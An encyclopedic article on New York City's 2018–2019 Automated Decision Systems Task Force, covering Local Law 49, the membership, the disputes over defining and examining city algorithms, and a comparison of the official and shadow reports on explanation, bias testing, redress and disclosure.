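# New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2018–2019

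## The law that created the task force and the people appointed to it

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force was a temporary advisory body that Mayor Bill de Blasio set up in May 2018. The City Council had required him to create it under Local Law 49 of 2018, which allowed it 18 months to report. Its job was to recommend how city agencies should explain their use of algorithms, test them for discrimination and inform the public about them. By the end it had 20 members, of whom nine were city officials and eleven came from universities, advocacy groups and a technology trade association.

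In its official report, published on 19 November 2019, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) offered what its co-chairs, three city officials, called consensus-based recommendations on a subject for which they had no model to follow. Critics, including some members, objected that the city had never given the task force a list of the systems it was advising on. Fifteen days after the official report, the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University (NYU), published a shadow report, *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), which set out the history of the process and a much longer list of proposals. Greyerbiehl (2020), in *Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, a paper for a privacy group, concluded that the city could have come up with the official report's broad ideas without a task force.

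### What an automated decision system is

Local Law 49 defines an automated decision system (ADS) as a computerized implementation of an algorithm used to make decisions or assist in making them.

High-school assignment is the best-known example in New York. Pupils rank the schools they want, and the Department of Education supplies each school's admission rules and preferences. The software then runs the Gale–Shapley algorithm. Each pupil applies to a first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and turns away the rest, who apply to their next choice and may displace someone there. The rounds continue until no rejected pupil has a school left to try. A pupil is assigned to a sixth choice because the first five schools filled their places with applicants who ranked higher under the schools' own rules. Neil Dorosin, who helped introduce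 the system, told Education Week (2017) that the algorithm was already public and that many people still did not understand it.

The city medical examiner's crime laboratory created the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret complex DNA samples, and thousands of criminal cases came to rely on it. According to ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms*, the inventors had acknowledged a 30 percent margin of error in one key input, and the program could not account for DNA that relatives may share. The source code stayed secret until October 2017, when a federal judge lifted a protective order at ProPublica's request. The city had stopped using the tool for new cases by that December, but officials saw no need to revisit the old ones.

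The words "assist in making" bring within the law's definition both the matching software, which produces the school assignment itself, and the DNA software, which produced evidence for people to weigh. Those words also cover more modest tools, such as the algorithms that Gizmodo reported the Fire Department has used to help choose which buildings to inspect.

### From source code to a task force

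James Vacca, a Bronx council member in his last months in office, chaired the Council's Committee on Technology. He had asked the police how they set staffing in his local precinct and thought their answers inadequate. On 24 August 2017 he introduced Int. 1696, a bill of 71 words, according to Kagan's *A Case for Clarity In the Age of Algorithmic Injustice*. The bill would have required any agency that used an algorithm to target services, impose penalties or police people to publish its source code, the human-readable text of the program. It would also have required the agency to let the public submit data to the system and see the results. Agencies would have had four months to comply.

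So many people came to the hearing on 16 October 2017 that the committee moved it to a larger room. Most of the public witnesses supported the bill. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) made the fullest case for disclosure, without which outsiders cannot find a system's faults. It argued that bias and error can enter when programmers choose and weight the factors, when they train a system on records of past discrimination, and when staff defer to results they cannot interpret. In Colorado, programmers had written more than 900 mistakes into a public-benefits system, which then denied Medicaid to eligible cancer patients and pregnant women.

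Existing freedom-of-information law offered them little help. In *Testimony of the Brennan Center for Justice*, Levinson-Waldman (2017) described trying to learn about the police department's predictive policing, which uses statistics to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit it. The department expected to spend about $45 million on the technology over five years. It rejected her July 2016 request and then her appeal, and handed over documents only after the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, sued that December. It still withheld the source code, arguing that criminals could learn where officers would patrol. She thought this unlikely because the programs direct officers to an area for part of a shift and do not reveal where each officer is at every moment.

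City officials said they agreed with the bill's aims but not its method. Don Sunderland, a deputy commissioner in the information-technology department, warned that published code would be a "roadmap for bad actors" and that the city might struggle even to identify the relevant code for some older systems. Craig Campbell of the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics doubted that the bill's scope had any workable limit, saying that "if you use a computer program, you're using an algorithm". Taline Sanassarian of the trade group Tech:NYC predicted that requiring companies to give up proprietary code would have a "chilling effect" on their willingness to do business with the city.

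Kagan's own doubt was whether publishing code would be useful. When the DNA software's code became public, most people could not understand it, and it took a 60-page review by a master's student to explain it. That is a fair reason not to expect much from code alone, though it also shows that one competent reader is enough to make publication worthwhile. The commercial objection was weaker, because the city writes the contracts. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, observed that New York is the biggest customer many of these vendors will ever have. At the hearing, Julia Powles, then at Cornell Tech, and two colleagues had proposed a compromise of publishing less than the full code and giving more attention to the data that drive the systems. Powles quoted Goodman in an article for The New Yorker, ArtsJournal's *New York City’s Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable* (2017).

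A second version of the bill followed that autumn. According to Richardson, it dropped the general duty to publish code and required the mayor to release a list of every ADS that city agencies used, including each system's purpose and the decisions it made or assisted. For each system, the city would also have to publish either a plan for releasing technical information or a detailed statement of why it could not release it. This draft added a task force to make recommendations. Powles described an intermediate draft, probably the same one, that would have required agencies to give the task force the information it needed.

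The administration rejected that draft too. On 7 December the committee approved a third version, Int. 1696-A, which kept the task force and removed every disclosure requirement. The Council passed it 47–0 on 11 December 2017. Vacca said that many of those involved wanted "to go a little slower". Government Technology's *Could New York City's AI Transparency Bill Be a Model for the Country?* reports his view that such changes were a normal part of legislating.

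Dropping the list of systems from the bill did more damage than dropping the source code requirement. A list of systems and their purposes reveals no code and little that an attacker could use, so most of the October objections barely apply to it. De Blasio's spokeswoman told Powles that publishing a contractor's proprietary information would breach the city's agreements and drive other companies away, but that is an objection to publishing code. The cost of compiling the list is a more plausible objection. abehmiel, an audience member, recorded in informal notes titled *Algorithmic transparency legislation hearing 10/16/17* that the city had no comprehensive list even of its data analytics teams, so somebody would have had to compile the inventory from nothing. But the lack of an inventory was also the best reason to require one, and the final text left the task force to start without it.

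### What Local Law 49 contains

The certified text, New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018), is about three pages long. It applies to agencies whose heads the mayor appoints. It defines an "agency ADS" as an automated decision system that such an agency uses to make, or help make, decisions on rules, policies or actions that affect the public. This definition is broader than the scope of Vacca's first bill, which covered only services, penalties and policing. The broader definition placed no burden on agencies at this stage, since the law no longer required them to disclose anything, but the task force later spent months on the question of which systems should count.

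The law required recommendations on at least six questions:

1. Which agency ADS should come under the procedures that the task force recommends?
2. How can a person affected by a decision request and receive an explanation of it?
3. How can the city determine whether an agency ADS has a disproportionate impact, a markedly worse effect on people of one race, age, gender, disability, immigration status or other protected group?
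4. What should the city do when a system with such an impact has harmed someone?
5. How can the city publish enough about each agency ADS for the public to "meaningfully assess" how it works and how agencies use it, with technical information "where appropriate"?
6. Is it feasible to archive these systems together with their data?

The mayor, or someone he designated, had 120 days to convene the task force and chose all its members, including the chair. Some members had to have expertise in the fairness, accountability and transparency of automated decision systems, and some had to come from charities representing people affected by the systems. The task force had to report within 18 months of its establishment, and the mayor had to publish the report within ten days of receiving it. The task force would dissolve 60 days after submitting the report. Before the law took effect, Harihareswara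 (2017), a programmer who had testified in October, pointed out in the blog post *Bill 1696 and Learning Old Systems* that the law gave the Council no say in the appointments and did not require public meetings.

The law also allowed the mayor, his designee or the chair to exclude members from any meeting that might involve information whose disclosure would break the law, interfere with law enforcement, compromise public health or safety, or reveal proprietary material. The law's last clause did not require anyone to disclose such information or to comply with the task force's recommendations.

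The law gave members no subpoena power and did not require agencies to answer their questions. A member who wanted to know how a police or benefits system worked depended on the goodwill of the agency that ran it, and a chair could lawfully exclude that member from the meeting where the agency explained it. Within days of the vote, Powles wrote that the Council itself had struggled to get basic facts from agencies, and that a body without legal powers would now have to rely on voluntary disclosure.

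### The date, the signature and the claim to be first

Local Law 49 took effect on 11 January 2018 without de Blasio's signature. The Council had sent him the bill on 11 December, and in New York City a bill becomes law if the mayor takes no action on it for 30 days. The city's lawyers certified that he had neither approved nor disapproved it in that time. The city code and the Council's record of the bill both give 11 January as the enactment date. Fordham IPLJ's *New York City’s Push for Accountable Algorithms* (2018) mistakenly reported that he signed the bill that day. Richardson and Greyerbiehl both give 17 January, but that is the day the mayor returned the unsigned bill. Richardson's own timeline supports the earlier date, since she puts the deadline for convening the task force at 11 May, 120 days after 11 January. De Blasio announced the task force on 16 May, five days late.

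According to Richardson, New York City was the first US jurisdiction to enact a law creating a task force to make recommendations on government use of automated decision systems (ADS). New York City Office of the Mayor's *Mayor de Blasio Announces First-in-Nation Task Force to Examine Automated Decision Systems* (2018) also called the task force the first of its kind in the country, and Greyerbiehl, who is critical of the outcome, accepts this. NYCLU's *City Council Passes First Bill in Nation to Address Transparency, Bias* made a broader claim, describing the bill as the first in the nation to seek oversight of government algorithms. That is doubtful because, by Richardson's account, more than ten US municipalities had already passed ordinances on police surveillance technology, much of which runs on algorithms.

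### The members

Vacca sent the mayor names of possible appointees on 15 December 2017. On 22 January 2018, a coalition of advocates and researchers wrote to the mayor asking that appointees disclose any ties to companies selling ADS to the city (Brennan Center for Justice, *NYC Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, 2018). They also advised him to leave out the police department, the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice and the medical examiner, because litigation or public criticism over their own systems gave them at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

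De Blasio took part of the advice. He appointed Brittny Saunders of the city's Commission on Human Rights as a co-chair, and among the members from outside the city government he chose three more people whom the coalition had named: Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist then at Drexel University and later at NYU; Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute; and Khalil Cumberbatch of the Fortune Society, which helps people leaving prison. Stoyanovich and Whittaker had signed the letter. But he also gave seats to the police and the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice. One argument for including them is that an agency that helps to write rules may be readier to follow them, and the police ran some of the systems that worried the public most. But because the task force's members could not compel answers, agencies with their own practices to defend took part while controlling what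 the other members could see.

The other outside members came from universities, advocacy groups and the technology industry. Solon Barocas of Cornell University and Microsoft Research studied fairness in machine learning, and Jeannette Wing directed Columbia University's Data Science Institute. Vincent Southerland ran NYU's centre on race, inequality and the law. Jennifer Rodgers had led an anti-corruption centre at Columbia Law School, Shelby Chestnut worked for the Transgender Law Center, and Afaf Nasher directed CAIR-NY, the New York chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations. Julie Samuels headed Tech:NYC, whose policy director had testified against the source-code bill. Maya Wiley of The New School was also an outside member, although she had been de Blasio's counsel from 2014 to 2016.

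De Blasio named twelve outside members in May 2018. One of them, the cybersecurity lawyer Judith Germano, left before the task force finished, as did Emily Newman, acting director of the Mayor's Office of Operations and one of the two original co-chairs. Jeff Thamkittikasem, who became director of that office, chaired the task force by the time it reported, with Saunders and the city's chief analytics officer, Kelly Jin, as co-chairs. The official report lists these three and 17 other members, six of them from the city's police, education, transportation, social services, children's services and criminal justice agencies. Outsiders outnumbered city officials eleven to nine, but the law set no voting rules that would have given a majority control, and officials held all three leading posts.

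Albert Fox Cahn, one of the task force's most persistent critics, is not on the list. The coalition had proposed him as a member when he worked for CAIR-NY, but the mayor appointed Nasher, the organisation's director. Richardson records that Cahn took part in the meetings on CAIR-NY's behalf throughout 2018. He later contributed to the shadow report for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which also published Greyerbiehl's paper.

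## The disputes over defining and examining the city's systems

Before it could recommend anything, the task force had to decide what counted as an ADS and examine some of those the city was using. By April 2019, almost eleven months after de Blasio announced its creation, it had done neither. The two delays made each other worse, because those who resisted showing examples cited the breadth of the law's definition, and members who had seen no systems could not test a better definition against them.

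### What counts as an automated decision system

Local Law 49 had already defined automated decision systems, but task force members found the definition hard to use from their first meetings. In its official report, the task force explains why with the example of a spreadsheet. An employee enters figures, adds them with a formula and acts on the total. The formula is an algorithm, a fixed series of steps that turns an input into a result. The spreadsheet program carries out those steps on a computer, and the total assists a decision. Read literally, the law covers the spreadsheet as well as a machine-learning model, which derives its rules from past records and might, for instance, predict where a fire is likely.

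The law's six questions concern only agency ADS, the systems that bear on decisions affecting the public, so the spreadsheet example is less troubling than it looks. A spreadsheet that adds up complaints about a building so that staff can decide whether to send an inspector is covered, and probably should be, but one that adds up an office's stationery orders is not. The word "decision" caused more difficulty, because agencies often act after a chain of smaller choices, and the task force found no single answer to which of those choices counted.

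Members who wanted to keep the definition broad feared that a narrower one would leave out tools that deserved assessment. Even simple software can have serious effects. A score that helps a judge decide whether to release someone before trial may be just a sum of points that a spreadsheet can calculate. Members who wanted a narrower definition thought a broad one would draw attention away from the systems the Council had in mind and make the recommendations impossible to carry out. Agencies would have little time for other work if they had to publish a description and test for bias every time an employee summed a column.

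In August 2018, a coalition of advocates and researchers had suggested a way to meet both concerns, in a letter included in AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019). They proposed a definition wider than the law's, covering any "software, system, or process" meant to aid or replace human decision-making. Agencies could then exempt whole categories, such as short-lived Excel formulae, if they listed the exemptions publicly, gave their reasons and let people challenge them. Task force members could then have argued about whether a particular exemption was justified, which is easier to settle than what the word "algorithm" covers.

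The task force's chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, told the Council in April 2019 that clarifying the definition had "taken more time than we originally thought". At a public forum on 30 May, the co-chairs announced a checklist on the task force's website for determining whether a tool was an ADS or an agency ADS. The checklist repeated the law's definition, and members said at the forum that they had not reached a consensus on it. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organisation, objected that the wording was too narrow and asked for the coalition's instead. Even if the law already reaches spreadsheets, the coalition's wording also covers the process around the software, such as the routine by which police officers act on a prediction.

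Members considered other definitions for many months but never agreed on one. They eventually kept the law's wording and turned to the first of the six questions, which was what systems the recommended procedures should cover. There they could rank systems by priority instead of defining them. Local Law 49 would have allowed them to start with that question, since none of the six required a new definition.

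### The members' requests and the ADS Cards

Members could only request information, because the law gave them no power to demand it. According to Richardson, outside members complained through the autumn of 2018 and the following winter that the city had told them nothing specific about the systems it used. City officials did brief them on the city's procedures for buying goods and services, protecting personal information, running administrative hearings and enforcing its human rights law. Members could learn from these briefings how a resident contests a summons, but not whether an algorithm was involved.

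Albert Fox Cahn, who attended the meetings for CAIR-NY in 2018, testified that an outside foundation effectively ran the process for much of the first year. It began by giving background briefings, then proposed policy language for members to ratify, and increasingly took on writing a first draft of the report. Members complained, and the city phased the foundation out. If Cahn is right, the task force had draft text for its report before it had examined any systems.

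Members did make progress on a method for examining a system. *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019) described "ADS Cards", a questionnaire for collecting specific details about a system from the people who build and operate it. The cards drew on recent research into standard documentation for automated systems, including "datasheets", which describe a set of data, and "model cards", which describe how a model works, its limits and the biases its makers know of. Stoyanovich had also worked on a "nutritional label" for software that ranks people or things.

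At the start of 2019 the city had the task force abandon the cards, for reasons that the two members said remained unclear. Privacy does not seem to be the reason, since a card can describe a system's purpose, inputs and known errors without releasing its source code or anyone's personal records. Completed cards would also have helped with the definition, because members could have compared real tools and asked which needed oversight.

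### Outside pressure and the hearing of 4 April 2019

In its August 2018 letter, the coalition had also asked the city to publish a list of each agency's systems and had offered the task force help. By Richardson's count, the letter listed more than 127 people and organisations that members could consult, on subjects from child welfare to voting rights. The co-chairs thanked the coalition but did not follow up, although they and some of the mayor's staff met a few advocates and experts without telling the other members.

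In a letter dated 1 March (AI Now Institute, *New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, 2019), the coalition asked the task force to begin consulting the public quickly, since its report was due by the end of the year. On 26 March the city comptroller, the elected official who audits city agencies, wrote to the co-chairs with questions about eight types of system that agencies were using. The next day the task force announced two public forums. The Council's technology committee, now led by Peter Koo, called the co-chairs to a hearing anyway.

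At that hearing, on 4 April, Thamkittikasem said the task force would not "produce a list of algorithms in use by the city". The co-chairs acknowledged that members had not agreed on a definition and had not reviewed any New York system. Stoyanovich and Barocas testified that, despite numerous requests, the city had not identified "even a single system". The city had suggested only the day before that two examples might follow, and had given no date. Stoyanovich and Barocas warned that a report built on hypothetical cases would be too abstract to apply.

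High-school matching shows how details about a system could lead to more specific recommendations. In its comments to the task force, the AI Now Institute pointed out that families could appeal against a school assignment only on set grounds, such as medical hardship, and that an error by the matching system was not one of them. That spring, 144 pupils had wrongly received rejections from a sought-after school because of an error. Knowing these facts, a task force could recommend a new ground of appeal, rather than only recommending that agencies provide some way to challenge decisions. Details are also needed to examine discrimination. The Department of Education published figures on who was enrolled at each school, but testing whether the matching process adds to segregation also requires data on the choices pupils made and the results they got.

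Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the Council to do three things:

- urge the city to give members enough information and examples, and amend the law to let them demand it if the city refused;
- extend the deadline if collecting the information needed more time;
- oversee the task force more actively and consistently.

In *Open Algorithms Law*, Haven and Selbst (2019) similarly asked the Council, on behalf of the research institute Data & Society, to ensure that task force members had access to details of the systems that specific agencies used. The official report reprints Local Law 49 in its 2018 wording, so the Council had adopted neither proposed amendment. A new power to demand information would have helped most, since extra months would have achieved little if agencies could still decline to answer.

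On 11 April the AI Now Institute published a chart of systems it had identified from press coverage and public documents. It covered child welfare, criminal justice, education, fire, housing, public benefits and public health. If outsiders could compile this, the city could have given its own task force at least a partial list. But an outsider's chart shows little about how a system works. Ángel Díaz of the Brennan Center told the task force that even after suing the police and winning, his organisation did not fully understand their predictive policing system. Cynthia Conti-Cook of the Legal Aid Society, which defends people who cannot afford a lawyer, described a tool that the Department of Probation used in recommending sentences for young people. A Canadian team had built it with Canadian data, and she did not believe that anyone had validated it for New York. The department could have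 confirmed or corrected that, and the task force was a natural body to ask it.

Koo sent Thamkittikasem a long list of questions on 26 April. He noted that Thamkittikasem had said at the hearing that he had taken no action to obtain examples. Yet by 15 April Thamkittikasem had told The Verge, a news site, that the task force was working on some examples, including two from the transport and education departments. Koo asked which systems these were and whether the city would supply a list voluntarily. Thamkittikasem replied on 22 May.

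### The city's reasons for withholding examples

The city cited privacy and security when members asked about its systems. According to the task force's official report, some members also worried about legal restrictions, proprietary information and how to identify systems under such a broad definition. Stoyanovich and Barocas agreed that privacy and security needed careful handling, but said such conflicts could not be "negotiated in the abstract". The harm from disclosure depends on the system and on what is disclosed. A pupil's list of preferred schools is private, for example, but the rule a school uses to rank applicants need not be. Members needed to know which facts about which system had to stay secret before they could weigh an objection.

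The wording of Local Law 49 supports the two members. The Council would have had no reason to let the chair exclude members from meetings on confidential or proprietary material if it expected the task force never to see any. The argument from the broad definition is even weaker. A broad definition is a good reason not to attempt a complete inventory, but it makes it easier to find one system that clearly qualifies. On privacy, Koo asked whether the city had considered removing identifying details, as the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics already did in its own work.

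The legal questions did need answers, and to get them the task force eventually developed protocols for legal review and obtained approval to look at four examples. The official report does not explain why the task force could not have started on those protocols in the summer of 2018.

### The four systems that members reviewed

One example came from each of the transportation, police, education and fire departments. The official report does not identify the systems, describe what members saw or give any dates, and Richardson's timeline does not include the reviews. They must have taken place between 4 April 2019, when the co-chairs told the Council that there had been none, and the report's publication in November. The school-matching software and the algorithms that help choose buildings for fire inspections are plausible candidates, but that is a guess. Without the names, readers cannot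 tell whether the report's recommendations would work for the systems that members examined.

Richardson's account is less favourable. She writes that many agencies resisted cooperating "or only provided selective information about one system". This may not contradict the official report, because she could mean that each cooperating agency described only one of its systems, which would fit four examples from four departments. If she meant one system in total, she may have been describing an earlier stage, since the two articles she cites date from April and September 2019, before the official report. Her charge that the information was selective is harder to check, but it deserves some weight because Meredith Whittaker, who sat on the task force, endorsed the shadow report.

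Even four full reviews would have left large gaps. Besides the co-chairs' offices, six city agencies had seats on the task force, and Koo had asked whether it would examine their systems. Three of the six, the Administration for Children's Services, the Department of Social Services and the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, supplied none of the four examples. Conti-Cook had urged the task force to evaluate the tool that informs bail decisions, which the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice was then helping to redesign. The tool was an obvious choice for review because that office had a representative on the task force and the tool could still be changed.

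### The public forums and community sessions

The lack of examples also limited what the public could contribute. The task force held two forums at New York Law School in Manhattan, on fairness and accountability on 30 April 2019 and on transparency on 30 May. It streamed both online and posted the videos and transcripts. Invited experts had the first two hours and the public had the last. Richardson reports that on 30 April the co-chairs closed the public part 30 minutes early, without explanation, after people began to question the task force. Some had asked whether the report would include real city systems, and outside members had answered that they were still in dispute with the city over access. On 30 May, twelve members of the public spoke. When the co-chairs answered their questions, other members added their own replies, and several criticised the slow progress and the city's secrecy.

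The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund asked how residents could discuss these systems without basic information about which ones agencies used and how they worked. The task force's experience supports this concern. It wrote in its official report that conversations were most productive when they dealt with policy areas people felt closest to.

The two reports differ on how many meetings followed. The official report gives a total of seven public meetings but describes two forums and six community sessions, which makes eight. Richardson counts three community meetings between July and September, in Queens, Staten Island and the Bronx, and separately records one on 27 June with tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn. She does not mention the other two sessions, which took place at an event held by the city's youth department. Together these make six community sessions, which suggests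 that the total of seven is a mistake.

The disagreement over publicity is more serious. The official report credits members, co-chairs and partner organisations with outreach that brought sessions to all five boroughs. Richardson says the task force never announced the three summer meetings on its website, even though Koo had asked it to list the one in Queens. The only public notices for that meeting were at the library that hosted it and on Koo's Twitter account, and few people came. Both accounts can be true, because invitations through partner organisations reach the people those organisations already know. The Brooklyn meeting came about after two tenants spoke at the May forum against their landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrance to their homes. Co-chair Brittny Saunders and Vincent Southerland, an outside member, went to meet them, but the task force's mandate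 did not cover a private landlord's system.

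## The official report and the shadow report, compared on the law's six questions

Both reports answer the six questions in Local Law 49. The task force left most detailed decisions to a new city office, while the shadow report proposed specific duties for agencies, some with deadlines.

### How each report was written

From April 2019, city staff collected more than 400 proposals from invited experts, organisations, members of the public and the task force's own members. The task force then looked for subjects its members might agree on, and admits that agreement sometimes meant choosing "more generalized recommendations" over specific ones. Some members had wanted a more precise scheme for deciding which systems mattered most, and some had wanted agencies to report highly detailed facts about each system, including why they used it and how it had performed. The final report contains neither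 the scheme nor the reporting requirement. A mayoral spokeswoman said in PoliticsNY's *“Shadow Report” Clashes With City Algorithms Report* that the final report represented a consensus of 19 of the 20 members and co-chairs.

Richardson edited the shadow report, which lists 26 other contributors, many from civil liberties groups and research institutes. They wrote it in anticipation of the official report and did not formally review it, so their proposals are not replies to the task force's. Some were much older, such as the definition of an ADS that they urged the task force to adopt, which came from the coalition's August 2018 letter. Richardson told PoliticsNY that the shadow report was a "last resort" after months of failed attempts to work with the task force.

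Twenty-two organisations endorsed the shadow report, including the tenants' association at Atlantic Plaza Towers. Meredith Whittaker, whom the official report lists as a contributor, also endorsed it. The shadow report was easier to write in one respect, because its proposals did not need the consent of the agencies that would have to carry them out.

### The Organizational Structure

The official report makes 27 numbered recommendations under eight headings. The task force labelled 17 with the law's questions they address and marked the other ten as general, meaning that they address none of the six directly. These ten include giving agencies enough money and staff, keeping procedures flexible and training employees to explain ADS to the public.

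Most of the other 17 depend on a central resource that the task force called the Organizational Structure. It would write citywide policies, advise agencies, receive information about their systems and recommend what to do about any problems. It would also develop the method for detecting disproportionate impact. The task force wanted it to have enough funding and access to expertise in law, data science, city operations and community engagement. But the task force did not specify whether the Organizational Structure should be a single office, and it set no date for any of the guidelines.

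Task force members disagreed about whether the proposed Organizational Structure should enforce the rules and what it could lawfully do, so the official report includes only the functions on which they agreed. Agencies could ignore its advice. In the shadow report, Richardson and her contributors instead asked the City Council to create a permanent, independent body by law, with the power to act against agencies that broke the rules.

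### Ranking systems by priority

The task force answered the first question, on coverage, with a priority ranking. A diagram in its report shows all computerised systems as the largest area. Inside it are the ADS that need no special management, followed by those of low, medium and high priority. A dotted line separates ADS from other software because members had not agreed where to draw the boundary. Agencies would examine their highest-priority systems first and move on to others as resources allowed.

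The task force grouped the considerations for ranking a system under four heads:

- **General characteristics:** what task the system performs, whether it helps make a decision or only explores data, and whether it uses machine learning or information that identifies people.
- **Explainability:** how complex the task is and how easily someone can describe the system to someone else.
- **Costs and benefits:** how urgently the agency needs the system, what it saves and how it affects staff.
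- **Impact:** how large and lasting the effects on people could be, what risks such as bias are known, and whether staff already review the results.

These are sensible things to consider, but the list doesn't weight them. An agency could defend giving a simple pre-trial points score low priority, because it is easy to describe and may use no machine learning, or high priority, because it affects a person's liberty. It is also unclear whether an urgent need for a system should increase or reduce scrutiny of it. The task force left these choices to the Organizational Structure, saying that the framework needed more time and might vary by agency.

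The ranking matters because reporting, publication and testing would all start with the highest-ranked systems. The task force asked for quality checks on agencies' choices, but the public might not see which systems an agency had ranked low. The shadow report avoids this by keeping the coalition's 2018 proposal to make exemptions public. The city could publish a list of all its systems and still examine the most serious ones first, which would be more manageable than assessing them all at once.

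| Question | Official report | Shadow report |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Agencies rank their systems under guidelines still to be written | A broad definition, with public exemptions that residents can challenge |
| Explanations | An online portal, existing channels and guidelines for replies | A reply within 20 days, or five business days on critical matters |
| Disproportionate impact | Internal assessments, starting with high-priority systems | A standard adapted to each system, with a "four-fifths" test as an example |
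| Redress | Officials meet and draw up an action plan | Stop using the system or redesign it, and a right to sue |
| Public information | Agency reports, after legal and security review | A public list of systems, with no exceptions |
| Archiving | Old versions of published reports, with most questions unresolved | Records of changes to each system's code or model |

### Explaining a decision

Suppose a resident applies for a city benefit. Software scores her application, a caseworker looks at the score, and the agency refuses her. She wants to know why.

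Under the official report's proposals, she could use the agency's existing channels or submit a question through a new online portal. The Organizational Structure would write guidelines on what agencies could disclose, how they should look into technical questions and how a resident might challenge a decision. The task force preferred to build on existing procedures because many city decisions already have them. Someone who receives a summons, for instance, can get a hearing. Using existing procedures would also spare her from dealing with one system for the refusal and another for the software. But no deadline would apply unless the guidelines later set one.

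Richardson and her contributors proposed that most people get an answer within 20 days, or within five business days for critical matters, including eligibility for public benefits. The answer would have to explain how to appeal and how long an appeal takes. Agencies would also publish the number of requests they received for each system, how many led to a challenge and what happened to those challenges, so that the Council could see whether the procedure worked.

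Yet even this reply might not tell her why she was refused. The shadow report lists what an explanation should contain: the system's function and purpose, how staff use it, the practices it is part of and how the agency measures its value. These items describe the system in general and leave out the fact about her income or household that lowered her score, although the law asked for an explanation of the decision "and the basis therefor". A better rule would have kept the five-day limit and required the agency to give the main reasons in her case.

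### Testing for disproportionate impact

The task force recommended that agencies test systems internally under protocols from the Organizational Structure, with outside experts helping where appropriate. At a minimum, the protocols should help agencies find differences between groups in both outcomes and errors. Comparing errors is useful because a fraud-detection program might flag the same share of two groups but be wrong twice as often about one of them, which a comparison of outcomes alone would miss. The official report has no guidance on how large a difference should cause concern.

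The shadow report does offer an example figure that agencies could adapt. If a system selects or affects members of a protected group at a rate that varies "by four-fifths or more", the agency should not use it without publicly showing that it is necessary for an important purpose and that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

The figure resembles the four-fifths rule in US employment law. Under the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines (EEOC, 1978), a group's selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for a disproportionate effect.

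Suppose a city system approves 50% of applicants from one group and 30% from another. The federal calculation is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, which is below 0.8, so the rule flags the system. If the highest approval rate is 50%, the rule flags the system when any other group's rate is below 40%.

Under the shadow report's wording, the same two rates would not be flagged. They differ by 20 percentage points, which is 0.4 of the higher rate and about 0.67 of the lower one, and neither fraction reaches four-fifths. If the difference is measured against the higher rate, the second group's approval rate would have to fall to 10% before the test flagged it. This is probably a drafting slip, since Richardson and her contributors are very unlikely to have meant to allow so much more inequality than the employment rule does. But an agency that copied the wording could pass a system that the federal rule would flag.

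Even the correct version of the four-fifths test is only a first check. The EEOC warns that a large gap may not count as adverse impact when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. If each group has ten applicants, rates of 50% and 30% mean five approvals against three, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. With 1,000 applicants in each group, rates of 50% and 42% pass the test, at 0.84, but a difference of 80 approvals is very unlikely to arise by chance.

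City agencies also select people for unwelcome outcomes, such as investigations. If a program flags 5% of one group and 3% of another, the ratio of the flagging rates is 0.6, which suggests a serious disparity. But the ratio of the shares not flagged, 95% and 97%, is about 0.98, which suggests almost none. A city standard would therefore have to specify which outcome to compare. It would also have to cover more groups than the federal rule, which concerns race, sex and ethnicity, because Local Law 49 also lists characteristics such as age, disability and immigration status.

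The federal guidelines may soon be withdrawn. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive rules on the subject but had not yet issued a final rule. Final action was projected for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the Justice Department concluded in a June opinion that the guidelines' framework was inconsistent with federal job-discrimination law. The city could still use the same arithmetic to decide which of its systems need a closer look.

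### Redress when a system causes harm

The task force recommended that if an assessment suggested an unjustified impact, the relevant officials should meet promptly and plan how to reduce or end it. The official report labels this recommendation as an answer to the question about testing, although it fits the question about redress better. The recommendations labeled as redress mostly concern inquiries and the new portal, and none gives a harmed person a new remedy.

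Richardson and her contributors would require an agency to stop using a harmful system immediately if a comparable non-automated process existed. If stopping would do more harm, the agency would have to announce a redesign and bring in members of the affected communities within 90 days. The shadow report also recommends that the Council give people the right to sue when an agency's use of an ADS has injured them.

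This is much stronger, but parts of it are hard to apply. Almost any system harms somebody by mistake, and the manual process that replaces it may be no fairer. The duty to stop also conflicts with the four-fifths proposal, which lets an agency continue if it can publicly justify the disparity. Neither report's answer on redress requires an agency to reopen past decisions, a gap the city's DNA software had exposed.

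### Publishing and keeping information

The task force recommended that agencies send the Organizational Structure information about their systems, with the most detail on the highest-priority ones. The information might include a system's purpose, the types of data it uses, a description of its source code and the results of any tests. After legal and security review, the Organizational Structure would publish the reports where the law allowed, beginning with the highest-priority systems. The public would have no way of knowing how many systems were missing. The reports' contents overlap with the ADS Cards that the city had the task force abandon.

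The shadow report calls for a list of the systems each agency uses, with no exceptions, published online and in print at public libraries. An agency could still withhold some details if it gave the Council and the comptroller a full explanation and identified what it could safely release. This proposal is close to the second version of Vacca's bill, which the administration had rejected in 2017. Source code is one of seven kinds of technical information that an entry "can include", so PoliticsNY overstated the proposal when it reported that the shadow report called on agencies to publish all their source code and place printed copies in libraries.

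Contracts with private companies often hinder disclosure. Most task force members agreed that proprietary restrictions could keep important information from the public, but they left the subject for later review. Richardson and her contributors proposed barring new contracts that prevented the required disclosures. If an existing contract did so, the agency would publish the company's name, the contract and its expiry date. They also advised agencies not to accept responsibility for legal claims arising from a company's software, a term they said the vendor SAS Institute required.

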